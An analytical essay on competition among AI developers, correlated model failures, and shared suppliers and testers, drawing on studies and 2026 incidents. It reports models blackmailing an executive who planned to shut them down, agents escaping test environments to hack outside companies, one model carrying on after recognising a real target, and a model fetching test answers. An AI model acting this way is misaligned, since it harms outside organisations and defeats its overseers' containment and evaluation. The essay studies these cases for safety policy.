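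Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by letting two firms continuously adjust their speed in response to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, so that firm can reduce the danger by pausing. If the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, they might either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. If the risk is high enough, even firms that care only about profit have no reason to race, and no regulator has to intervene.

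At intermediate risk, restraint depends on each firm noticing quickly when the other cheats. Suppose safety advances half as fast as a firm could develop its models, and firms hide new models for six months before releasing them. A cheater could then gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working within each company could shorten this delay by reporting on unreleased models.

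Armstrong and colleagues reach a different result, that knowing more about rivals is dangerous, because the teams in their model choose their level of caution only once. Those teams can use information only to decide how much caution to give up, while firms that keep responding to each other can also use it to punish cheating. AI companies release new models every few months, so the repeated game better describes most of what they do. A final sprint, in which one company expects to pull permanently ahead, would be more like the single race. Fudenberg and Koh also study only two firms, and a truce among ten would probably be harder to keep.

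### One mistake is enough

More developers could add danger even if none of them cared about winning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone but must guess whether an action would do more good than harm. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic person decides. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought that a few of them "could do little harm".

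Suppose five developers have each trained a model that would be harmful to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With ten developers it is 65%. The problem is worst when the harm is modest, because more people will mistake it for a benefit. It is also worse when nobody can undo the release, as with published weights.

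The 41% figure depends on the five developers judging independently. If they all relied on the same flawed test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a release would fall to 10%. Similarity among developers is therefore an advantage here, although it makes them poor backups for one another. However, all five would release the model in that 10% of cases, which might make little difference if a single release is enough to cause the harm.

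Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers could share their evidence before deciding whether to release a model. A developer that alone wants to release a model could treat that as a sign that it is mistaken. Developers could also vote, and if release required three of the five to judge the model safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 41% to under 1%. Scientists have done something similar. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms), and they resumed it under common guidelines after a conference at Asilomar the following February.

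National law can also take the decision away from individual companies, but then the most permissive country may decide instead. The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one developer can block a beneficial action. If a worthwhile pause required all five developers to agree, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause would fail 41% of the time.

One objection is that people who act alone have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, takes the objection further. The objection is a good reason not to require a vote before every release, but a weaker one where a single mistake could kill a great many people,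 since no number of good decisions by people acting alone would make up for it.

### Having fewer developers

If more developers add danger, one answer is to have fewer. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and favour joint projects and shared technology, which reduce enmity. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. A merger has a practical advantage over an agreement to slow down because nobody has to check whether a rival is secretly cheating.

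The case for merging developers is weaker than it looks, however. In Polborn's contest, going from five developers to two makes things worse, and merging helps only when the last two become one. In Gan's figures, going from three developers to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, but a common rule for all three would lower it to 6% and keep their ownership separate. Separate ownership matters because of the concern about concentrated power that led Forethought to oppose a single Western project. A merger of American companies would also leave their Chinese rivals in the race.

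Somebody has to enforce a common rule, and an agreement among competitors to slow their research risks violating antitrust law. Gan argues that regulators could distinguish limits on research from agreements on prices, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. The rule also has to bind everyone. If only one of the three developers slowed to the common-rule pace, the other two would reduce the share of their computing power devoted to capability only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what binding all three would achieve.

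By the same reasoning, Gan doesn't expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to slow AI development much. Six AI and chip companies signed the voluntary agreement in September 2026. It calls for them to audit their safety controls but sets no limit on the speed of development.

### How developers behaved in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company might "adjust" its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause. It looks like Polborn's contest written into company policy, with the least careful developer setting the standard for the rest, though OpenAI attached four conditions. It would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully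 increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. If OpenAI met these conditions, its standards could fall towards a reckless rival's but would stay above them. Because the clause only permits an adjustment, it shows that OpenAI anticipated pressure from rivals but not that it gave in.

Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy institute GovAI. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make such commitments alone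 "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a passage of the policy quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

This is the clearest case of a developer weakening a promise and naming competition as a reason. But a company that found a promise burdensome would have a motive to blame its rivals, and Anthropic also wanted a more flexible policy than an automatic trigger. The episode fits poorly with one part of the theory. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that rivals will slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, but by Anthropic's account, none did after it made its pledge in September 2023. Perhaps the pledge wasn't credible, as its end suggests, or perhaps a promise to pause only under certain conditions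 gave rivals nothing to respond to until those conditions arose.

Anthropic's handling of its Claude Mythos model is evidence against this case. On April 7, 2026, the company revealed that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic had not released the model, whereas a company that cared only about getting ahead would have put it on sale. But holding back a finished model is a smaller sacrifice than pausing the training of the next one, and the announcement was good publicity.

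The restraint may have delayed the danger only briefly. On July 21, 15 weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. This shows that a rival's systems could also carry out serious attacks by then, though it isn't a direct comparison of the two companies' models. One developer's caution protects the public only until another developer has the same capability, and the benefit of the delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix in the meantime.

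OpenAI's reaction to that incident is harder for the bleakest models to explain. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training. If the risk of a shared catastrophe cancelled out of every company's calculations, a warning of one shouldn't have made any company pause. Fudenberg and Koh's model explains the pause better, since firms that come to see the risk as higher have more reason to hold back. But a company whose systems have just broken into other people's computers needs to find out what went wrong, and would probably pause to do so even if it had no views about catastrophe. Pausing to repair a failure is also different from agreeing to develop more slowly.

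The companies' requests that summer fit the theory better than the pause does. In June, less than four months after abandoning its own pledge, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a similar request in the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which said that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing down alone. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had expressed much the same view. One would expect such requests from people who are in a race and would rather go more slowly. A company that asks for a common rule also loses nothing until the rule is adopted.

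None of these cases isolates the effect of competition. Every developer involved had several strong rivals throughout, so nobody can compare its conduct with what it would have done without them. Other things also changed during the same period, including the models' abilities, governments' interest and the amount of money investors had at stake. The companies' own explanations aren't reliable evidence either, because a company can blame rivals to excuse weakening a promise, or attract customers by appearing cautious. A better test would compare how long the same developer spends on safety testing when a rival has just released a stronger model with how long it spends when none has.

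## How often models from different developers fail together

The cases for and against having more developers both assume that the number of developers matters, but a third view is that it matters little, because rival models are so alike that five developers may protect the public little better than one. The five-developer calculation relied on a guess that a tenth of each developer's risk had a common cause. Several teams have measured how often models from different developers fail together.

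### A better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Before the measurements, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when competing firms all adopt a more accurate algorithm, their decisions can get worse on average, even if nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

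Here is a simplified version. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to whoever hires them. A human evaluator ranks them correctly 90% of the time and otherwise puts the best candidate last. The algorithm makes the same mistake only 3% of the time. If both firms use their own evaluators, the best candidate goes unhired only when both evaluators overlook her, which happens 1% of the time. If both use the algorithm, it happens 3% of the time. A firm's average gain is then:

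| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 7.45 | 7.31 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 7.66 | 7.35 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up with 7.35 when they could have had 7.45.

The loss is small here and in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples. In one, three firms get 0.551 each with the shared algorithm and 0.552 with separate evaluators. In another, two firms lose about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies how large the loss can get in a related model and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad". Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm.

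Sharing an algorithm can even help if the typical mistake is different. Suppose the algorithm and the human evaluators each rank the worst candidate first 10% of the time. With the shared algorithm, somebody hires the worst candidate 10% of the time. With two separate evaluators, it's 19%, because either one can make the mistake. As with the five developers, independence lowers the risk when everyone has to fail for the harm to occur, and raises it when one failure is enough.

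Rival AI developers sell different algorithms, but they may build them from some of the same components. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Picking on the Same Person* that systems sharing components such as data sets or base models will tend to fail the same people. How far this is true of today's models has to be measured.

### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options, on a Hugging Face leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

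When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. This matters because people often check one model's answer by asking another. If both make the same mistake, the check makes the user more confident in the wrong answer.

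When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, but on HELM only by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a much larger effect: two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models, regardless of who made them. One of the closest pairs was a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated link, which gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

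Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if firms ranked applicants at random. Much of that gap probably reflects accurate rankings, since any competent recruiters would agree that some applicants don't suit the job.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. In its simplest form, the measure takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

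similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its own group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, developers' models will become worse backups for one another as they improve.

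Similarity also affects AI judges, the models that developers use to mark other models' work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked a much smaller model from its own family 71% correct and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller model scored 41% and the Meta model 51%. Choosing a judge from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee fair marking, which weakens schemes in which rivals test each other if models do the marking.

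The most striking figure comes from forecasting, though it is also the least reliable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

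But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, and the outcome is the same for every model. That alone produces a high correlation. Two forecasters who each toss a coin to choose between 45% and 55% make unrelated forecasts, but if half the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.99. The models' shared tendency to expect too much is better evidence that they are alike.

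### When every model is wrong

All these figures describe pairs of models. To know whether a whole sector could fail, one needs the joint failure rate, which is the share of tasks on which every model in a group is wrong. Pairwise error correlation, the usual measure of how strongly two models' errors coincide, can't provide it. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions:

| Question | Wrong in case 1 | Wrong in case 2 |
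|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | Nobody |

In both cases, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair shares one error, so every pairwise statistic is the same. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in case 1 and on none in case 2.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often models from different providers all fail on the same problem. The test covered 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7. On one set of 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted 2.3%.

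One explanation for the gap is that there are some problems every model fails. Suppose these make up 5% of problems, and each model independently fails a fifth of the rest. Two models then both fail on 8.8% of problems, five all fail on 5.03%, and 67 all fail on 5%. Adding models soon stops lowering the joint failure rate much, as happened when five developers shared a common cause of failure. The statistical model doesn't include problems that every model fails, so its predicted rate keeps falling towards zero as the group grows. In Chen's data, a simpler version of it fitted pairs of models exactly but predicted a joint failure rate for all 67 that was 2.5 times too low.

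Seventeen problems are not many. The 95% confidence interval for the joint rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and the size of the gap is sensitive to method. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the wrong kind of correlation and found a gap of 32 times. The counts on Chen's other tests are smaller still:

| Test | Questions | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
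| Harder competition mathematics | 298 | 13 (4.4%) |
| Programming contests | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 |
| Graduate science, written answers | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

The 67 models sat both mathematics tests, while 18 took the programming test and 52 the multiple-choice science test.

The two science rows use questions from the same set, and Chen found the same contrast when comparing identical questions in both formats. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the contrast. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all would be wrong would be about one in three million. Multiple-choice tests, which most of the pairwise research relies on, can therefore hide questions that no model can really answer, and most real work doesn't come with a list of options.

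Chen's results also offer some support for having many developers. The best single model got 16.4% of the mathematics problems wrong, and on about two-thirds of those some other model had the right answer, but it is hard to know which one. On an easier set of questions with 15 models, Chen tried four automatic methods of picking the model to trust. The best method captured 9% of the possible gain, which was not distinguishable from zero. Majority votes among three models did worse on average than the best of the three. Rivals' models are thus a more useful backup when people can see that an answer is wrong, as when a program crashes, than when the mistake looks like any other answer.

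### Why the models are alike

Companies' names poorly predict which models will fail together, so Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better predictor in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of responses through a file-compression program, because two texts with a similar structure compress better together than apart. They then removed the part of this effect that came only from the texts' length and choice of characters.

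They compared the results with the models' mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, with an average correlation of −0.216, which accounts for about 5% of the variation left after those controls. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the structure of the writing was held fixed.

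The measure still had some practical value. When Tieman and Markou chose groups of five models that wrote as differently as possible and had them vote, the groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think the benefit was small partly because today's models offer little diversity. They suspect this is due to similar training data, architectures and methods, and perhaps also to distillation between models.

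Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain why shared data is the hardest of these to overcome. When a model errs because of chance events in its training, retraining it may fix the mistake. But retraining doesn't help if the data lacks what the model needs to get the answer right.

Suppose five banks train lending models on the same 1,000 records, and one qualified borrower in a thousand belongs to some unusual group. There is a 37% chance that the records include nobody from the group, in which case all five banks may reject every member of it. If each bank had its own 1,000 records, the chance that all five sets missed the group would be 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, avoiding such shared failures requires more data. AI developers all train on large parts of the public internet, so they are closer to the banks that share one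 set of records.

### Misconduct instead of mistakes

Exam answers are a poor guide to whether models from different developers would deceive or sabotage people under the same conditions. The best-known comparison is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), which tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers as assistants with access to email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

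These rates don't measure correlation in the way the exam studies do. Even if the five models' choices were independent from run to run, all five would choose blackmail 47% of the time, because each does so often. The test does show that one situation can lead models from five rival companies to the same misconduct, so a customer who replaced one with another in that situation would have gained little. But Anthropic built the scenario to leave the models few other ways to reach their goals, and developers have since replaced all five. The result is a warning about a shared tendency, but a weak guide to how often current models would misbehave together in real offices.

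The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a real case of AI systems misbehaving together. Tieman and Markou cite it because hundreds of agents joined in and few refused. But all of them belonged to OpenAI, so the incident is evidence about copies of one developer's models. Nobody knows whether another company's agents would have refused.

### What counts as independent

The strongest criticism of the exam studies comes partly from people who had argued that monoculture was a problem. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shares co-authors with both Kim and colleagues' study and the original theory. It argues that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expected, and that researchers have to choose this baseline.

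Kim and colleagues, like Goel and colleagues, calculated their baselines mainly from the models' accuracy, without allowing for some questions being harder than others. Suppose two unrelated models each get 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones right, on a test with equal numbers of both. Each model gets 30% wrong overall, so based on accuracy alone, we would expect both to be wrong on 9% of questions, but both are wrong on 15%. The simple version of Goel and colleagues' formula gives them a similarity of 0.3, even though all they have in common is that both do worse on hard questions.

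Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a standard method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty. Once they accounted for difficulty, most of the correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had concluded that difficulty didn't explain their trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Estimating a separate difficulty for every question, as Jo and colleagues did, is a more demanding test.

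Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real similarity between models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared unrelated, which is hard to believe of models from one company. The method had classed whatever these models got wrong as difficult, and so explained away the errors they shared. The similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. If every model in the world had the same blind spot, this method would class the affected questions as hard and detect no monoculture. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

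They therefore draw no conclusion about monoculture on Helm, whose models may be too similar to test for it. They find some monoculture on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a wider range of models. Its models fall into two clusters that seem to reflect who made them and how, rather than which subjects they are good at.

The dispute matters for choosing a remedy, but not for counting how often every model fails. Unlike the predicted 2.3%, Chen's 5.2% needs no baseline, because it is the share of problems that every model got wrong. If no model can answer a hospital's question, the hospital is in the same trouble whether the question is hard or the models share a flaw. But a developer with different data and methods might correct a shared flaw, while no new developer will help with a question that the technology as a whole cannot answer. The remedy then is to keep people from relying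 on models for such questions.

When a test's official answer is wrong, good models all give the correct answer and are marked wrong for the same "mistake". This affects the best models most, because they make few real mistakes. Suppose 3% of the official answers on a four-option test are wrong. Those questions account for about 6% of the apparent errors of a model that really gets 40% of questions wrong, but about 38% of the apparent errors of one that really gets 5% wrong. This could explain some of the trend for more accurate models to make more similar errors.

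It could also affect Chen's count, since a program marked the mathematics answers by comparing them with stored ones. If nine of the 17 shared failures came from faults in the test, the joint rate would fall to 2.4%, about what the pairwise correlations predicted. The prediction would also fall somewhat, because those nine problems raise the correlations. People could check the 17 problems by hand in a day or two, and this would tell us more about the joint rate than leaderboard data from another thousand models.

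### From exam questions to rare disasters

Benchmarks can refute the claim that models fail independently just because different companies made them, but it is much harder to infer from them how often severe failures would coincide. On Chen's mathematics problems, every other model shared nearly a third of the best model's errors. If a third of each developer's risk of severe failure came from a common cause, instead of a tenth, the yearly chance that all five fail would be about 0.7% instead of 0.2%. But there is no particular reason to expect the shared fraction of that risk to match the shared fraction of mathematics errors.

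These tests are also too small to measure rare joint failures. They have a few hundred or a few thousand questions, while a disaster might begin with one request in a million. Even if models had never all failed together on 330 questions, the true rate could be nearly 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions without a joint failure. Researchers also can't work out the rare joint failures from the common ones, because sets of models whose pairs fail together equally often can differ widely in how often all of them fail together.

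Severe failures could be either less or more correlated than exam errors. Developers test hardest for the worst harms and use different safeguards, so a dangerous request that gets past one developer's safeguards might fail against another's, as some of the jailbreaks did in OpenAI's 2025 tests. However, attackers adapt to the models, unlike benchmark questions. An attacker who finds a prompt that works on every model can use it repeatedly, even if it would be rare among ordinary requests.

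## Suppliers and testers that rival developers share

Companies that train different models can still fail together if they depend on the same suppliers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes advanced AI chips for both Nvidia and Google. Amazon, Google and Microsoft train their own models and rent computing power to rival developers. Developers use much of the same open-source software, hire some of the same contractors to write and grade training examples, and send their models to some of the same outside firms for testing. In the summer of 2026, an error at one of those testing firms affected three leading developers.

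### What can go wrong at each kind of supplier

If TSMC's factories stopped, developers would struggle to expand, but the chips already in data centres would keep working. The stoppage would probably slow AI progress rather than make it more dangerous. A security hole in a widely used chip would be worse, because it might expose several developers' model weights at once.

Cloud failures matter most to customers who keep a second developer as a backup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each developer's own faults stop its service 0.5% of the time and each cloud company also fails 0.5% of the time. A hospital whose main and backup developers both run on one cloud will have no working model for about 44 hours a year. If they run on different clouds, the hospital will have no working model for less than an hour a year. The number of developers a hospital uses is therefore a poor measure of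 how well protected it is. Large developers often spread their work over several clouds, which reduces the danger, but customers can't easily check which cloud is serving them.

Bad training data is harder to notice than an outage. If a contractor's staff grade medical answers by an outdated guideline, every developer that buys the grades may train its models to give the same wrong advice. Distillation can also pass on a competitor's mistakes, and the developer that copies the answers can't inspect the data behind them to find those mistakes. A flaw in a shared software library exposes everyone who installed the library to the same attack, and each of them has to install the fix.

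Outside testers can overlook a danger, so that several developers release harmful models believing they are safe. Testing can also cause harm directly, as happened in 2026, because it may involve asking a very capable model to hack into systems with some of its safeguards switched off.

### The fault at Irregular

Irregular, a company with offices in Israel and the US, tests how well new models can hack. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The tests run in simulated company networks, and developers turn off some safeguards for them to learn what a model can do, including when someone has bypassed its protections.

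Some of Irregular's test machines were connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said otherwise. Irregular had also given one fictional target company the same name as a real website. In a few runs, models broke into real organisations' systems, mostly treating them as part of the exercise.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three incidents, across six test runs, that affected three organisations. The earliest was in April. In the most serious, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. By publication, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

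OpenAI (2026) reported a similar case on August 4, after Irregular told the company that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's own data, though its audit was continuing. Meta's case is less well documented. According to Robinson (2026), the founder of the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator had given the Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness at another company. Meta had not published a full report by August 10.

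Irregular and Anthropic differ on how much the incidents had in common. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes them all to "a single evaluation scenario" and treats the later disclosures as the same underlying issue that a customer first made public on July 30. Anthropic's more detailed account describes three scenarios, only one of which involved the matching name. All three had the unintended internet connection, so they share a cause, but Irregular's description of a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Irregular does say that several customers' models targeted the website with the matching name, so rival companies' models seem to have broken into the same obscure, poorly protected site.

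It is also unclear whether the fault was Irregular's alone. Anthropic calls it a misconfiguration but also blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites a source who said that the test environment had internet access to make it realistic, and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, the developers could have caught the problem by asking one more question. Anthropic accepts that both sides could have checked the connections beforehand and watched the tests as they ran.

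The failures occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, which is rare enough for a casual check to miss. If Anthropic had read 1,000 runs at random, it would have had a 4% chance of finding any of the six. It would have needed to read about 15,000 for a 50% chance. Automatic monitoring, which Irregular compares to finding "a needle in a highly suspicious haystack", is also difficult because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce records full of attacks.

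The three models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had probably reached a real system, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its written reasoning and then dismissed it. An unreleased research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. A model that reliably stopped would have protected its developer from most of the consequences of the supplier's mistake. However, Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. All three models were also Anthropic's own, so the incidents don't show whether different developers' models would have differed as much.

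### How one disclosure led to others

OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on July 21. In response, Anthropic began checking its own test records on July 23. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, had identified all three incidents by July 24, and told Irregular about them on July 27. Irregular told OpenAI about the incident involving OpenAI's models on July 29.

By admitting one failure, OpenAI seems to have helped uncover another of its own within eight days, through a competitor and a supplier they shared. Irregular says it reviewed its logs after working with a customer on the problem, which fits this sequence, though it doesn't name the customer.

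This is probably the best evidence from 2026 that having several developers can help with safety. Anthropic had been running tests of this sort since February 2025 and had missed the incidents from April onwards until a break-in involving a rival gave it a reason to look. A lone developer could also have searched its old records after a scare of its own, but Anthropic was able to learn from a rival's, and the two organisations it reached learned of intrusions they had missed.

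The benefit depended on companies' willingness to publish embarrassing facts. OpenAI may have had little choice, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and begun to contain it before OpenAI's announcement, as Robinson reports. Anthropic could more easily have kept quiet, since the organisations it reached hadn't noticed. Irregular knew about several customers' incidents but held back its own report until all the relevant customers had commented publicly. That is normal courtesy towards clients, but it lets the companies that a public warning will embarrass decide when it is issued.

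Sharing a tester also made the repair quicker. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new process for containing them. That one decision protected all of its customers. If each developer had used a different firm, every firm with the fault would have had to find and fix it separately.

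The warning didn't reach everyone in time. On July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began its own hacking test with internet access deliberately switched on. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public. This was a small case of one developer's failure contributing to another's, rather than two failures sharing a cause.

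### Did the summer's incidents have one cause?

Robinson argues that people who treat the incidents as one escape repeated at several companies "get the story wrong". His comparison also takes in Moonshot's Kimi K3. The American testing firm Frontier Security found that this model had fetched the answers to a test instead of solving it, because the network rules left the site that held them within reach. He concludes that the controls failed in different ways:

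| Developer | Who ran the test | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | OpenAI | Models used an unknown software flaw to get out of a closed environment |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Irregular | Machines had internet access by mistake |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | AISI | Internet access was intentional, but the instructions set no clear limits on its use |
| Moonshot | Frontier Security | Network rules were too loose and left the answers within reach |

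On this reading, the shared supplier explains only the second row. Counting each developer in each row gives seven cases, but these involve only four separate failures of control. Robinson notes that the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reached a similar view of the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases and warned that confusing them could lead organisations to fix the wrong thing.

He also thinks the incidents all involved weak control of the conditions in which people test dangerous abilities. A shared practice can be a common cause just as a shared supplier can. But almost any two accidents resemble each other in some way, so a more useful test is whether a single repair would have prevented both. Disconnecting Irregular's machines would have prevented only the incidents in the second row. Strict limits on internet access at every testing organisation would have prevented those in the second and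 third rows, and probably the fourth. They might not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's models already had no direct internet access and found a way out.

Anthropic draws the same distinction between its own incidents and OpenAI's, calling its own closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has an obvious interest in describing them that way. Its evidence supports that description of how the models got online, since they used an open connection. The evidence supports it less well for what the models did once online, because one model kept going after recognising that a system was real, and Anthropic says the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

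The facts don't clearly favour spreading the work over more testing firms. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each used a different firm, Irregular's error would have affected only one of them. But the victims were outsiders, who can be harmed by a single careless tester. Three firms, each of which might leave a connection open, could cause more break-ins in total than one careful firm. The argument for several testers is stronger when the worry is a missed danger, because a second firm with different methods may catch what the first overlooked.

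### Banks that share AI providers

Banks that buy AI are in a similar position to developers that buy testing. Weistroffer (2026) studied their exposure for the European Central Bank (ECB) in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. According to EconoTimes' summary, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), institutions can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks. One might score borrowers and another might manage a portfolio, but both rely on a small group of model and cloud providers. Banks can also be exposed through other companies whose businesses AI is changing. Weistroffer calls for better data on who uses what and stronger oversight of critical providers.

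The ECB's data on actual incidents cover technology suppliers in general. About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside provider, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). Malicious acts made up a fairly small share of the major incidents, most of which had limited effects. No cyber incident has yet become systemic in the euro area's banking system. The ECB adds that big suppliers can also make banks safer, since they may get early access to the best AI models and have the skill to use them for defence. A small bank that left a large cloud company to avoid concentration might end up with worse security.

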